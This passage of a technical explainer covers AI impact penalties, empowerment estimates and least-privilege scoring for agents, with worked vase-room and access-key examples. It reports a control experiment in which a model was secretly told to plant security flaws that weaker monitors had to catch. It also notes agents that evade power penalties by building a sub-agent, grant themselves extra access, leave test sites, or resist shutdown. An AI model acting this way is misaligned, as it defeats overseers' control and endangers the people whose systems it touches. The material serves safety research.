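Because o can't be negative, h can be as large as m/p, up to a limit of 1. With p = 1% and m = 0.01, h can be 1, so people could lose every goal they care about with no loss on the other 99%. To be sure that h is at most 0.1, the reviewer would need m to be at most 0.001. If half the goals in D mattered to people, an m of at most 0.05 would be enough.

A high average is no better as evidence. With p = 1%, m can reach 0.99 when people lose nothing at all.

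The bound also works when people care about some goals more than others. Let H be a distribution that weights goals as people do, L(R) the loss for goal R, and C the largest value of H(R)/D(R) for any goal. Then

E_H( L ) = Σ_R D(R) · ( H(R)/D(R) ) · L(R) ≤ C · E_D( L )

In the vase room example, the designer who gave the careful goal a probability of 0.05 measured a loss of 0.05. If the room's two users instead have equal weight in H, that goal has a weight of 0.5. C is then 10 and the bound is 0.5, which equals the two users' average loss.

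The bound is useful only if D includes every goal in H, because otherwise C is infinite. The average must also count only losses. In average optimal value, gains offset losses, so if people's goals make up 1% of the total and people lose everything, a gain of about 0.01 on each of the other goals leaves the average unchanged. AUP avoids this problem by using absolute differences, which are never smaller than the loss.

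Independent uniform rewards do very badly by this standard, because the chance of drawing any particular goal is zero. Counting near misses hardly helps, because with 20 end states, the chance that a random draw comes within 0.1 of a given goal on every state is at most 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴. If using random goals protects what people care about, it must be because different goals depend on the same things.

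### Being able to go back

One guarantee covers every goal at once and needs no distribution. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove it for goals with rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can certainly get back to its earlier state within k steps, it can return, collect nothing on the way in the worst case, and then pursue any goal as well as it could have before. Its attainable utility is therefore at least γᵏ times what it was, and the loss is at most

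(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The largest possible attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of that for a return trip of k steps. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 5% for a five-step trip and 63% for a hundred-step trip. The paper's theorem assumes that the agent can travel both ways, and it sets k to the length of the longer trip, so it limits gains as well.

Unlike the bound from shares, this one protects goals that nobody thought of. But Turner and colleagues point out that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to return to the initial state. Nobody can unbreak the vase, and a robot that collects a coin or uses up fuel can't return either, even if its task is harmless. If the state includes a log of actions, no agent ever returns to an earlier state. A repair that works only 90% of the time also weakens the guarantee, from 5% to 14% for a five-step trip.

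The argument sometimes still holds if the agent restores only the features that people's goals depend on, so a missing coin doesn't matter when no goal concerns it. Someone must again specify which features those are. The guarantee also covers only what the agent could achieve, and it counts the harm at each step as at most one unit of reward, so an hour of severe pain counts for no more than an hour in which nothing good happens.

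### The case for arbitrary goals

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner originally argued that AUP doesn't require the designer to list possible effects or judge which are good. He conjectured that goals loosely related to cleaning or stacking pallets would be enough to make a factory robot move carefully. He thought random goals might be enough for more advanced agents, because power helps achieve goals of all kinds.

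The score reflects losses people care about when an action affects every goal equally. For example, if a robot's attainable utility is proportional to its battery charge whatever its goal, draining half the battery halves its attainable utility for every goal. The average loss is then 0.5 under any distribution over goals, and people's goals lose the same amount as all the others. Turner adds that if people can recognize an action as having a big impact without appealing to complicated values, the reason is probably simple, and many other goals are likely to depend on it too.

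The reviewer can check part of this by looking at the spread of losses as well as their average. An average of 0.01 could mean that the loss is 1% for every goal, or that it is total for one goal in a hundred and zero for the rest. The standard deviation is zero in the first case and about 0.1 in the second. A small spread suggests that the sampled goals share a resource, but it isn't evidence about kinds of goals missing from the sample.

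Results with random goals in small grid worlds and SafeLife suggest that goals did have something in common in those environments. Turner expected the method to be less reliable for weaker agents, which may not model the connections between their abilities to achieve different goals. Naiff and Goel note that a powerful enough agent can do harm and still keep its ability to achieve its goals, because it has so many possible actions. They also describe how an agent could avoid penalties on gaining power by building a second agent whose abilities don't count as its own.

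### Whether impact can be free of values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that a measure of impact can hardly be objective, safe and useful all at once. He calls a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it prevents any catastrophe, and useful if it leaves the AI system able to do worthwhile work. A measure can easily be objective and safe if it doesn't have to be useful. For example, if no task earns a reward above 1 and every action except waiting has a penalty of 2, the agent will always wait.

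In the vase room, sealing the vase away permanently and breaking it have the same penalty when goals favor an intact vase and a broken one equally. Any limit on the penalty therefore allows both or forbids both. If the owner is happy to have the vase sealed away but doesn't want it broken, a measure that treats the two outcomes alike can't allow the sealing and prevent the breaking.

In Shah's example, DeepMind's AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe if people had cared above all about staying better than machines at Go. Turner replied that people who lose at Go can still switch the program off, whereas real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many goals. He knew of no terrible outcome with a low objective impact. This reply is more convincing for disasters that affect nearly everything, where the average loss is large, than for harm to a few people or objects. Turner later wrote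 that Shah's three criteria were about right.

Krakovna also largely agreed with Shah when Filan (2021) interviewed her. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but it could be special, and telling the two cases apart requires information about people's preferences. Krakovna didn't think a measure had to avoid such information, which designers can put into the features or into the weights on different options. They then discussed whether this is any easier than teaching an agent human values in general. Krakovna was unsure, but suggested that a separate term for low impact would make the reward function easier to interpret.

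Naiff and Goel give more reasons to expect that impact is easier to learn than value. An estimate of impact has to be accurate only for the mild actions the agent will be allowed to take, and overestimates are fairly safe. People also agree more about impact than about value. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. When people disagree, a designer can count an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is. That rule protects minorities, but it also lets a single person with unusual concerns block many actions.

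Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that a score that ignores the value of outcomes can favor harmful ones. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases ten tons of oxygen and another releases eight tons of poison for the same output, the system chooses the poison at every penalty weight above zero, unless the weight is so high that the plant shuts down. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so were free.

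AUP can in principle avoid this, because its value functions could assign different values to oxygen and poison. But Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to write functions that are accurate enough in all states, and point out that a designer can misspecify them like any other reward. They also worry about chaotic environments, where almost any movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that predicts well would then predict a large difference between acting and waiting, and might never act. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, so that disturbances from other sources average out. They knew of no method that had put this into practice.

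### What economists and philosophers learned from measuring freedom

Economists have long tried to put a value on a set of options before anyone knows which option a person will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set now and one object from it later, and who find every set at least as good as any of its subsets. Such people can be described as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a set, or menu, A is

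V(A) = Σ_s π(s) · max u_s(x), with the maximum over all x in A

Here s is a possible taste, π(s) is its weight, and u_s(x) is the utility of option x to someone with that taste. The formula is the same as the one for average optimal value in the vase room, with end states as options, reward functions as tastes and D as the weights. An option adds nothing unless it is better than all the others under some taste, so ten patterns of shards are worth no more than one if nobody cares about the pattern.

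Standard formulas of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs, a limitation that *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) addresses. A vase goal with a weight of 0.05 and a loss of 10 has the same effect on the value of every menu as one with a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 1. So if a reviewer asks people to rank sets of options, the rankings reveal only the product of a goal's probability and its importance. That product is enough to calculate a penalty, but the reviewer shouldn't read it as a probability.

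The list of tastes is also hard to recover. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) enrich the set of things people choose between and obtain a unique set of possible future preferences, which Kreps's model doesn't provide. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) combine choices among menus with people's later choices to work out when people correctly anticipate those later choices and when they completely miss a taste that then turns up. The designer who never thought of the vase has missed a taste in this way, and only the later requests can reveal it.

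Another line of work tries to measure freedom without any reference to tastes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, begin with three conditions:

- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

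Only ranking sets by their number of options satisfies these conditions. The first condition makes "intact vase" and "broken vase" tie. Adding any third option to both gives two pairs that also tie, and repeating this makes all sets of the same size equal. The second condition then ranks larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu call the result a "naive principle." Independent uniform rewards rank states in the same way in the vase room.

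The third condition is the one to reject because it ignores how similar the options are. Under it, a choice between two patterns of shards counts as much as a choice between shards and an intact vase.

The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a deeper objection to counting in his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, arguing that how much a restriction matters depends on how significant the blocked purpose is. He compared London, where people could worship freely but traffic lights stopped them many times a day, with Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Counting restricted acts could make Albania the freer place. Isaiah Berlin had warned of the opposite danger, that whoever defines what people really want can make freedom mean anything. Both concerns apply to a weighted penalty. The people affected should supply the weights, and a reviewer should be able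 to see how much the result depends on them.

### A test with held-out goals

The most direct test compares the score with losses on goals not used to design it. The reviewer asks the people affected to write down what they want to be able to do, and withholds some of these goals from whoever chooses the features, the goal distribution and the penalty weight. For each action, the reviewer calculates the loss on the withheld goals, using the abilities of the people who would pursue them.

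Suppose people who use the vase room write 20 such tasks. Five require the vase for flowers, one requires only that the vase, an heirloom, stay unbroken, and one requires the lamp to be dim. The other 13 need neither object. The robot could break the vase, seal it away, or jam the lamp at full brightness. For each action and each of three ways of modeling the room, the table compares the share of tasks the action makes impossible with the drop in average optimal value under independent uniform rewards.

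| Action | Held-out tasks lost | Lamp on or off | Lamp with ten settings | Ten lamp settings and ten shard patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0.30 | 0.089 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| Seal the vase away | 0.25 | 0.089 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| Jam the lamp | 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.176 | 0.039 |

None of the models gives a ranking of the actions that matches the ranking from the tasks. The first gives all three actions the same score, the second ranks the lamp first, and the third gives breaking the vase by far the lowest score. Refining the model makes it worse here because the robot can choose the pattern of shards.

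Comparing rankings makes sense because a penalty weight can correct a score that is off by a constant factor but can't correct a wrong order. The reviewer should also look at each person's losses separately, since one person may own all the tasks that fail. Small samples can also miss failures. If an action leaves all 20 held-out tasks possible, up to 14% of similar tasks could still fail, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 tasks.

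Next, the reviewer varies the designer's choices by merging and splitting features, and by replacing independent rewards with feature-based goals, sparse goals and goals weighted by the people affected. The reviewer has to run the calculations in code where possible. Filan told Krakovna that he had once written down how relative reachability would behave in a test case and later found he was completely wrong. The reviewer also has to understand the test itself. Krakovna explained that in the sushi world, a penalty for being unable to return to the start appears to pass only because the agent can't return no matter what it does.

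The reviewer has to search for low-scoring actions, not only check a random selection, because an agent that optimizes a penalized reward will search for them too. One way is to use the penalty of a harmless, useful action as a limit and search below it for the action that does the most damage to held-out goals. In the third model, this search finds the broken vase at once. The search can find only harms that the held-out goals cover, so people should also look through low-scoring actions and say which ones they would object to. New objections become goals for the next round. Searching for harmless actions with high scores shows how much useful work the penalty would prevent.

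Lindner and colleagues suggest two tests that suit systems already in use. Evaluators can run a trading system on historical data to see how it would have behaved, and on deliberately extreme inputs to see how it might behave in new situations.

A reviewer should report the result as a range. For breaking the vase, the three models give scores from 0.0005 to 0.089, and they also rank the actions differently. Reporting only the middle figure of 0.023 would hide that the choice of features determines the result. The range covers only the models that someone tried, so it is not a confidence interval.

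### Setting the penalty during use

Even with a good score, designers must choose a penalty weight λ. They often start high and lower it until the agent does its job, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may jump straight from doing nothing to doing harm. Sometimes no λ works. For example, suppose a careful plan has a reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4, a harmful plan has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.6, and waiting has zero for both. The agent waits if λ is above 1.67 and chooses the harmful plan if λ is lower, so it never chooses the careful one.

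*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the 2026 method inspired by AUP, adjusts λ after every decision:

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η · ( ℓ_t − α )

Here ℓ_t is the loss from the latest decision, between 0 and 1, α is the highest acceptable average loss, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05, one full violation raises λ by the same amount that 19 safe decisions lower it.

The designers choose the auxiliary scoring functions by hand, such as the five ethical criteria in the text games. In the main coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three versions of each change, and in about half of the 300 cases it had secret instructions to put a security flaw into the most thorough version. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each reviewed a proposed change alongside four random files from the same project. Always choosing the most thorough version let through a flaw in 55% of cases and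 solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, the method let through a flaw in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the least thorough version, which never had a planted flaw, solved 12%.

Much of the value judgment lies outside the auxiliary set. Someone has to define the loss, and also a default action that never causes any. The text games had no such action, so the experimenters used whichever option had the fewest violations according to a language model applying 13 categories of wrongdoing. The guarantee is that after t + 1 decisions, the average loss is at most

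α + ( (λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1 ) / (t + 1)

where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks. It requires that the default is always safe, that the controller observes every loss, and that every other action has a penalty above zero. A car on a highway may have no such default, as Lindner and colleagues say of doing nothing there.

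Auxiliary scores can meet these conditions even if they are arbitrary numbers, as long as every other action scores differently from the default. Poor scores do make the method less useful. If harmful actions score only slightly differently from the default, λ has to rise until it blocks helpful actions too. Meeting the target is therefore no evidence that the scores reflect what people care about, and a reviewer still has to test them on held-out goals.

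The guarantee can also be weak until many decisions have been made. If λ̄ is 2, λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the target is 0.05, the limit is still 0.26 after 100 decisions and takes 2,100 decisions to come within 0.01 of the target. Random errors in observing the loss average out, and delays matter less over time. But if the judge of violations can consistently understate losses by 0.03, the long-run limit rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

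An average also counts a disaster the same as any other full violation, which is a loss of 1. A target of 1% over 10,000 decisions allows about 100 full violations. The paper acknowledges that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions for those.

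## A worked example with a software agent's access rights

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to update the code in one of its ten repositories, each of which holds one software project. The agent can log in with one of two keys. The narrow key lets it change that repository. The administrator key also lets it change the other nine and decide which employees can log in and what they can change. Either key lets the agent change 50 cosmetic settings, such as the colors of internal web pages. A reviewer has to judge how much unneeded power the agent would have with the administrator key.

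### Scoring the two keys

The simplest list treats each item as one goal, so ten repositories, the staff access rights and 50 settings make 61 goals. The score is the share of these goals that the agent could attain. This equals average attainable utility if every goal is equally likely, success gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting.

The surplus is the difference between the score of the key under review and the score of the narrowest key that is enough for the task:

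surplus = Σ_g w_g · ( C_g(key) − C_g(narrowest sufficient key) )

Here w_g is the weight of goal g, and the weights add up to 1. C_g is 1 if the agent could attain g with that key and 0 otherwise. The agent can attain 51 of the 61 goals with the narrow key and all 61 with the administrator key, so the surplus is 10/61, or about 0.16.

The figure of 0.16 is low only because 50 of the goals are settings that hardly matter to anyone, so a reviewer could mistake it for a modest excess. The table shows how the figure changes when the reviewer changes the list of goals but keeps the keys the same.

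| Goals on the list | Narrow key | Administrator key | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 51/61 | 61/61 | 0.16 |
| All cosmetic settings counted as one goal | 2/12 | 12/12 | 0.83 |
| No cosmetic settings | 1/11 | 11/11 | 0.91 |
| No cosmetic settings or staff access | 1/10 | 10/10 | 0.90 |

The last row is the most worrying because it leaves out staff access, so a reviewer cannot see that the agent could lock people out, yet the surplus changes by only 0.01. Giving staff access a larger weight doesn't solve this. If it counted as much as all ten repositories together, the surplus would be 0.95 with it on the list and still 0.90 without it. The reviewer should therefore name the surplus powers next to the score.

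Dividing one score by the other gives 1.2 for the full list and 11 without the settings. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that call more tools than a task needs, uses a similar ratio of tools called to tools needed. It notes that these ratios can look large when a task needs only one tool. An agent can also get a ratio of 1 by skipping a tool it needed and calling one it didn't.

Sampling makes the problem worse, as it did for rare vase tasks. A reviewer who draws five different goals at random from the 61 will miss all ten surplus powers 39% of the time and staff access 92% of the time. For a 95% chance of including staff access, the reviewer would have to draw 58 goals, which is little less work than checking all 61.

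The surplus also depends on which key is used for comparison. If the company had never created a narrow key, the administrator key would be the narrowest one available, so its surplus would be zero. Comparing each key with the task, which needs only one of the goals, is safer. On the full list, the surplus over the task is 50/61, or 0.82, for the narrow key and 60/61, or 0.98, for the administrator key. Without the settings, it is zero for the narrow key and 0.91 for the administrator key.

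Finally, a key can allow more than its description suggests. A third key might cover the one repository and staff access rights but no other repository. Counting only the access it lists, the key allows 2 of the 11 substantive goals, for a surplus of 0.09. But the agent could use it to grant itself access to the other nine repositories and so attain all 11 goals, which makes the surplus 0.91.

### Scoring the staff

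Before the agent starts, the staff can attain all 11 substantive goals. If the agent uses the administrator key to remove their access, they can attain none, and their score falls from 1 to 0. The agent's own score stays at 1, just as a robot that locks out the vase's owner keeps all its own options.

The cosmetic settings can also hide this loss. If anyone can change them without logging in, the staff can still attain 50 of the 61 goals after the lockout, and their score on the full list is 0.82.

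The agent might never remove anyone's access, so the reviewer should also work out the lowest staff score the agent could cause with each key. With the administrator key, this is 0. With the narrow key, the agent could at worst permanently ruin the code in one repository, leaving the staff with 10 of 11 goals, or 0.91. Unlike an expected loss, these figures don't require a forecast of what the agent will do. If the chance of a full lockout were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be only 0.001.

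Each employee also needs a separate score, as in the test with held-out goals. If the agent locked out one person in a staff of 20, the average score would fall only to 0.95, even though that person could no longer achieve anything on the list.

### What the reviewer should record

Two reviewers can look at the same keys and report 0.16 and 0.91 without either making an arithmetic mistake. Each reviewer has to write down six decisions to make such figures comparable.

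| Decision | Choice in this case | Effect of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide which key to issue | Predicting misuse would also require a forecast of the agent's goals |
| Features | Code in the ten repositories and staff access rights | Without access rights, a lockout changes nothing in the model |
| Goals | One for each of the 11 items, attained in any number of steps | Counting only the rights a key lists would miss those the agent could grant itself |
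| Weights | Equal, with staff access also reported separately | Equal weights on all 61 items would give the settings 82% of the total |
| Whose power | The agent's and each employee's | The agent's score alone doesn't change when it locks out the staff |
| What the task requires | Changing one repository | Comparing only existing keys could make the surplus zero |

The staff should help write the list of goals, for the same reason they should supply held-out tasks. They are also more likely than the reviewer to know whether the update will need a second repository. If it does, the company can extend the narrow key to that repository, and the agent can then attain 2 of the 11 goals.

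### Empowerment estimates for language model agents

Few real systems come with a clear list of items like the 61 in this example. Measuring empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but the result still depends on which features are chosen. If every item in the invented company were an independent switch, the agent's empowerment would be 51 bits with the narrow key and 61 bits with the administrator key. Without the cosmetic settings, it would be 1 bit and 11 bits, respectively.

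Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment, from records of agents that work through text. Effective empowerment is the average amount of information that an agent's action carries about the state a random number of steps later. Ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over all ways of acting, but effective empowerment uses the agent's actual behavior. An agent that held the administrator key but only edited its one repository would therefore score no higher than it would with the narrow key.

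Their method, EELMA, first uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation come out similar. It then trains two scores: one rates how well a later observation fits the current one, and the other also takes the agent's action into account. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of effective empowerment. Song and colleagues checked the estimates in small text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate it directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

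They then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The observations were text outlines of web pages, and the actions were browser operations such as clicking, typing, scrolling and opening an address. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which newer models have since overtaken. On three of the four sites, higher empowerment was associated with higher reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relationship. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though none of the five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, exceeded 0.16.

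One of their tests resembles the choice between two keys. They turned off automatic login on a site for shop administrators, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never logged in, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs. The average empowerment estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The difference between valid and invalid details was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

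EELMA therefore identified logging in as a step that gave the agent more access, although nobody had specified that this step mattered. But the agent had to log in to do its tasks, so none of this gain was surplus. The estimate would not show whether the tasks required the gain.

Song and colleagues also report cases where the estimate was high for the wrong reasons. On the simulated Reddit site, about 40% of Qwen's runs left the test for real websites. The variety of pages raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents call tools, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had estimates of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 on airline tasks, in the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks the order reversed. The smaller models made up many invalid tool calls, and each produced a different error message, which the estimate counted as influence. Error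 messages had the same effect here as cosmetic settings have on the list of 61 goals.

One remedy is to restrict the features used in the score. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to maximize their own empowerment in games and simulated robot tasks, without language models. They warn that an agent can score highly by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables." In Crafter, a survival game, they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. If they had included health, a skill for losing health would have counted as control. The agent still saw everything when choosing its actions. The invented company could likewise leave the colors out of the score while still letting the agent see them.

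Access, belief and ability can also differ. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes what an environment makes possible, what an agent believes is possible and what the agent can actually do, but has no working definition of the last. An agent that doesn't realize its key covers staff access rights has that power only in the first sense. A reviewer deciding which key to issue should still count this power, since the agent may discover it later.

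The person's side is harder to estimate. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* concerns coding assistants. The state is the text of the program so far. The assistant suggests text to add, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then continues writing. The training method takes programs that people have written, uses a language model to find how far each continuation stays predictable, and trains the assistant to write that part and then stop. It doesn't list the programmer's goals or calculate the programmer's empowerment in full.

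In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but the model's state contains only program text, so if a suggested script removed a colleague's access when run, the colleague's loss would not appear in the model.

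### Counting what a configuration allows

The closest real counterpart to the invented case is *AuthorityLens* by Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026). They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and weighted them equally. They then determined which were attainable in 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. Identity and access account for 57 of the outcomes, or 9.5%. In the invented case, staff access makes up a similar share of the list, 9.1%, when cosmetic settings are excluded, but only 1.6% when they are included.

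Chen and colleagues also recorded who has to take part in bringing about each outcome. Codex and its user can together bring about 597 of the 599 outcomes when Codex has to ask for approval, and full access raises that number to 599, so the surplus by that count is only 0.003. But the share of outcomes Codex can bring about alone rises from 0.53 (318 outcomes) to 1 when it no longer has to ask.

The same distinction applies to the administrator key. If an employee had to approve every use of the ten surplus powers, all 11 substantive goals would remain attainable, but the agent could attain only one of them on its own. Chen and colleagues give half credit for an outcome that needs one other participant, so the agent would score (1 + 10/2)/11, or 0.55. This scoring treats every approver as equally careful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most permission requests.

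They also found that a mode's name doesn't reliably indicate its power. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent can still run system commands, so it can attain the same 537 outcomes as in building mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes those commands, which cuts the number from 552 to 76. Anyone who overlooks a way to bring about an outcome will underestimate these shares, as with the third key.

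How long an agent keeps its access also matters. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the capabilities that an agent could use but doesn't need at each step, summed over the task. Suppose the update takes four steps and only one of them changes the repository. Without the cosmetic settings, the administrator key gives 10 + 3 × 11, or 43 unneeded capability-steps. The narrow key gives 3, or none if the company issues it only for the step that needs it. Including the settings adds 200 to each total, making them 243 and 203.

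Yu and colleagues replayed 12 workflows they had written. Full access gave an average of 117.33 unneeded capability-steps. Granting everything the task would need from the start gave 26, and granting each capability on first use but never withdrawing it gave 13. Withdrawing each capability after its step gave zero, but this requires knowing in advance exactly what every step needs. The figure for full access depends on how many capabilities Yu and colleagues listed.

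### Whether agents use the surplus

An agent with too much access might still choose the narrow option. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The narrow tools could fail temporarily, as real services do. Six of the eleven models used a broader tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it chose a broader tool after trying two narrow ones.

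In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios with eight models and labelled each tool with a privilege score from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. Tools that use the normal personnel process score 3 or 4, and tools that bypass it or use master credentials score 8 or 9. The labels reduced early use of broader tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed that use until the narrow tools had failed. Labels worked better with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a broader tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

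A reviewer could use costs like these as weights. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted them from a written guide, and an independent person who scored 150 of the tools was within two points of them for 88% of those tools. But weights from 1 to 10 can't make a long list of trivial goals negligible. If each cosmetic setting has a weight of 1, each repository 3 and staff access 9, the settings still make up 50/89, or 56%, of the total weight, and the administrator key's surplus is only 0.40.

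Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, avoid adding up unlike things by rating each action separately, from 0 to 1, on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. For each kind, they take the highest rating in the whole run and subtract the level that a reviewed standard allows for the task. Anything below that level counts as zero, so restraint of one kind can't offset an excess of another, and fifty harmless settings wouldn't dilute the result.

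They used this excess as a penalty when training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On 500 held-out tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking the rules rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.6% and the other two about 86%. The method scores what an agent does or attempts, so an agent that held the administrator key but never used the extra powers would show no excess.

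Whether an agent seeks more power than its task requires is a separate question. Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put leading models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for behavior such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. After correcting for scoring errors, they estimated rates of such behavior between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. A reviewer can't use these rates as the chance of a lockout, because they cover many milder actions, and an agent could also remove the staff's access by mistake.
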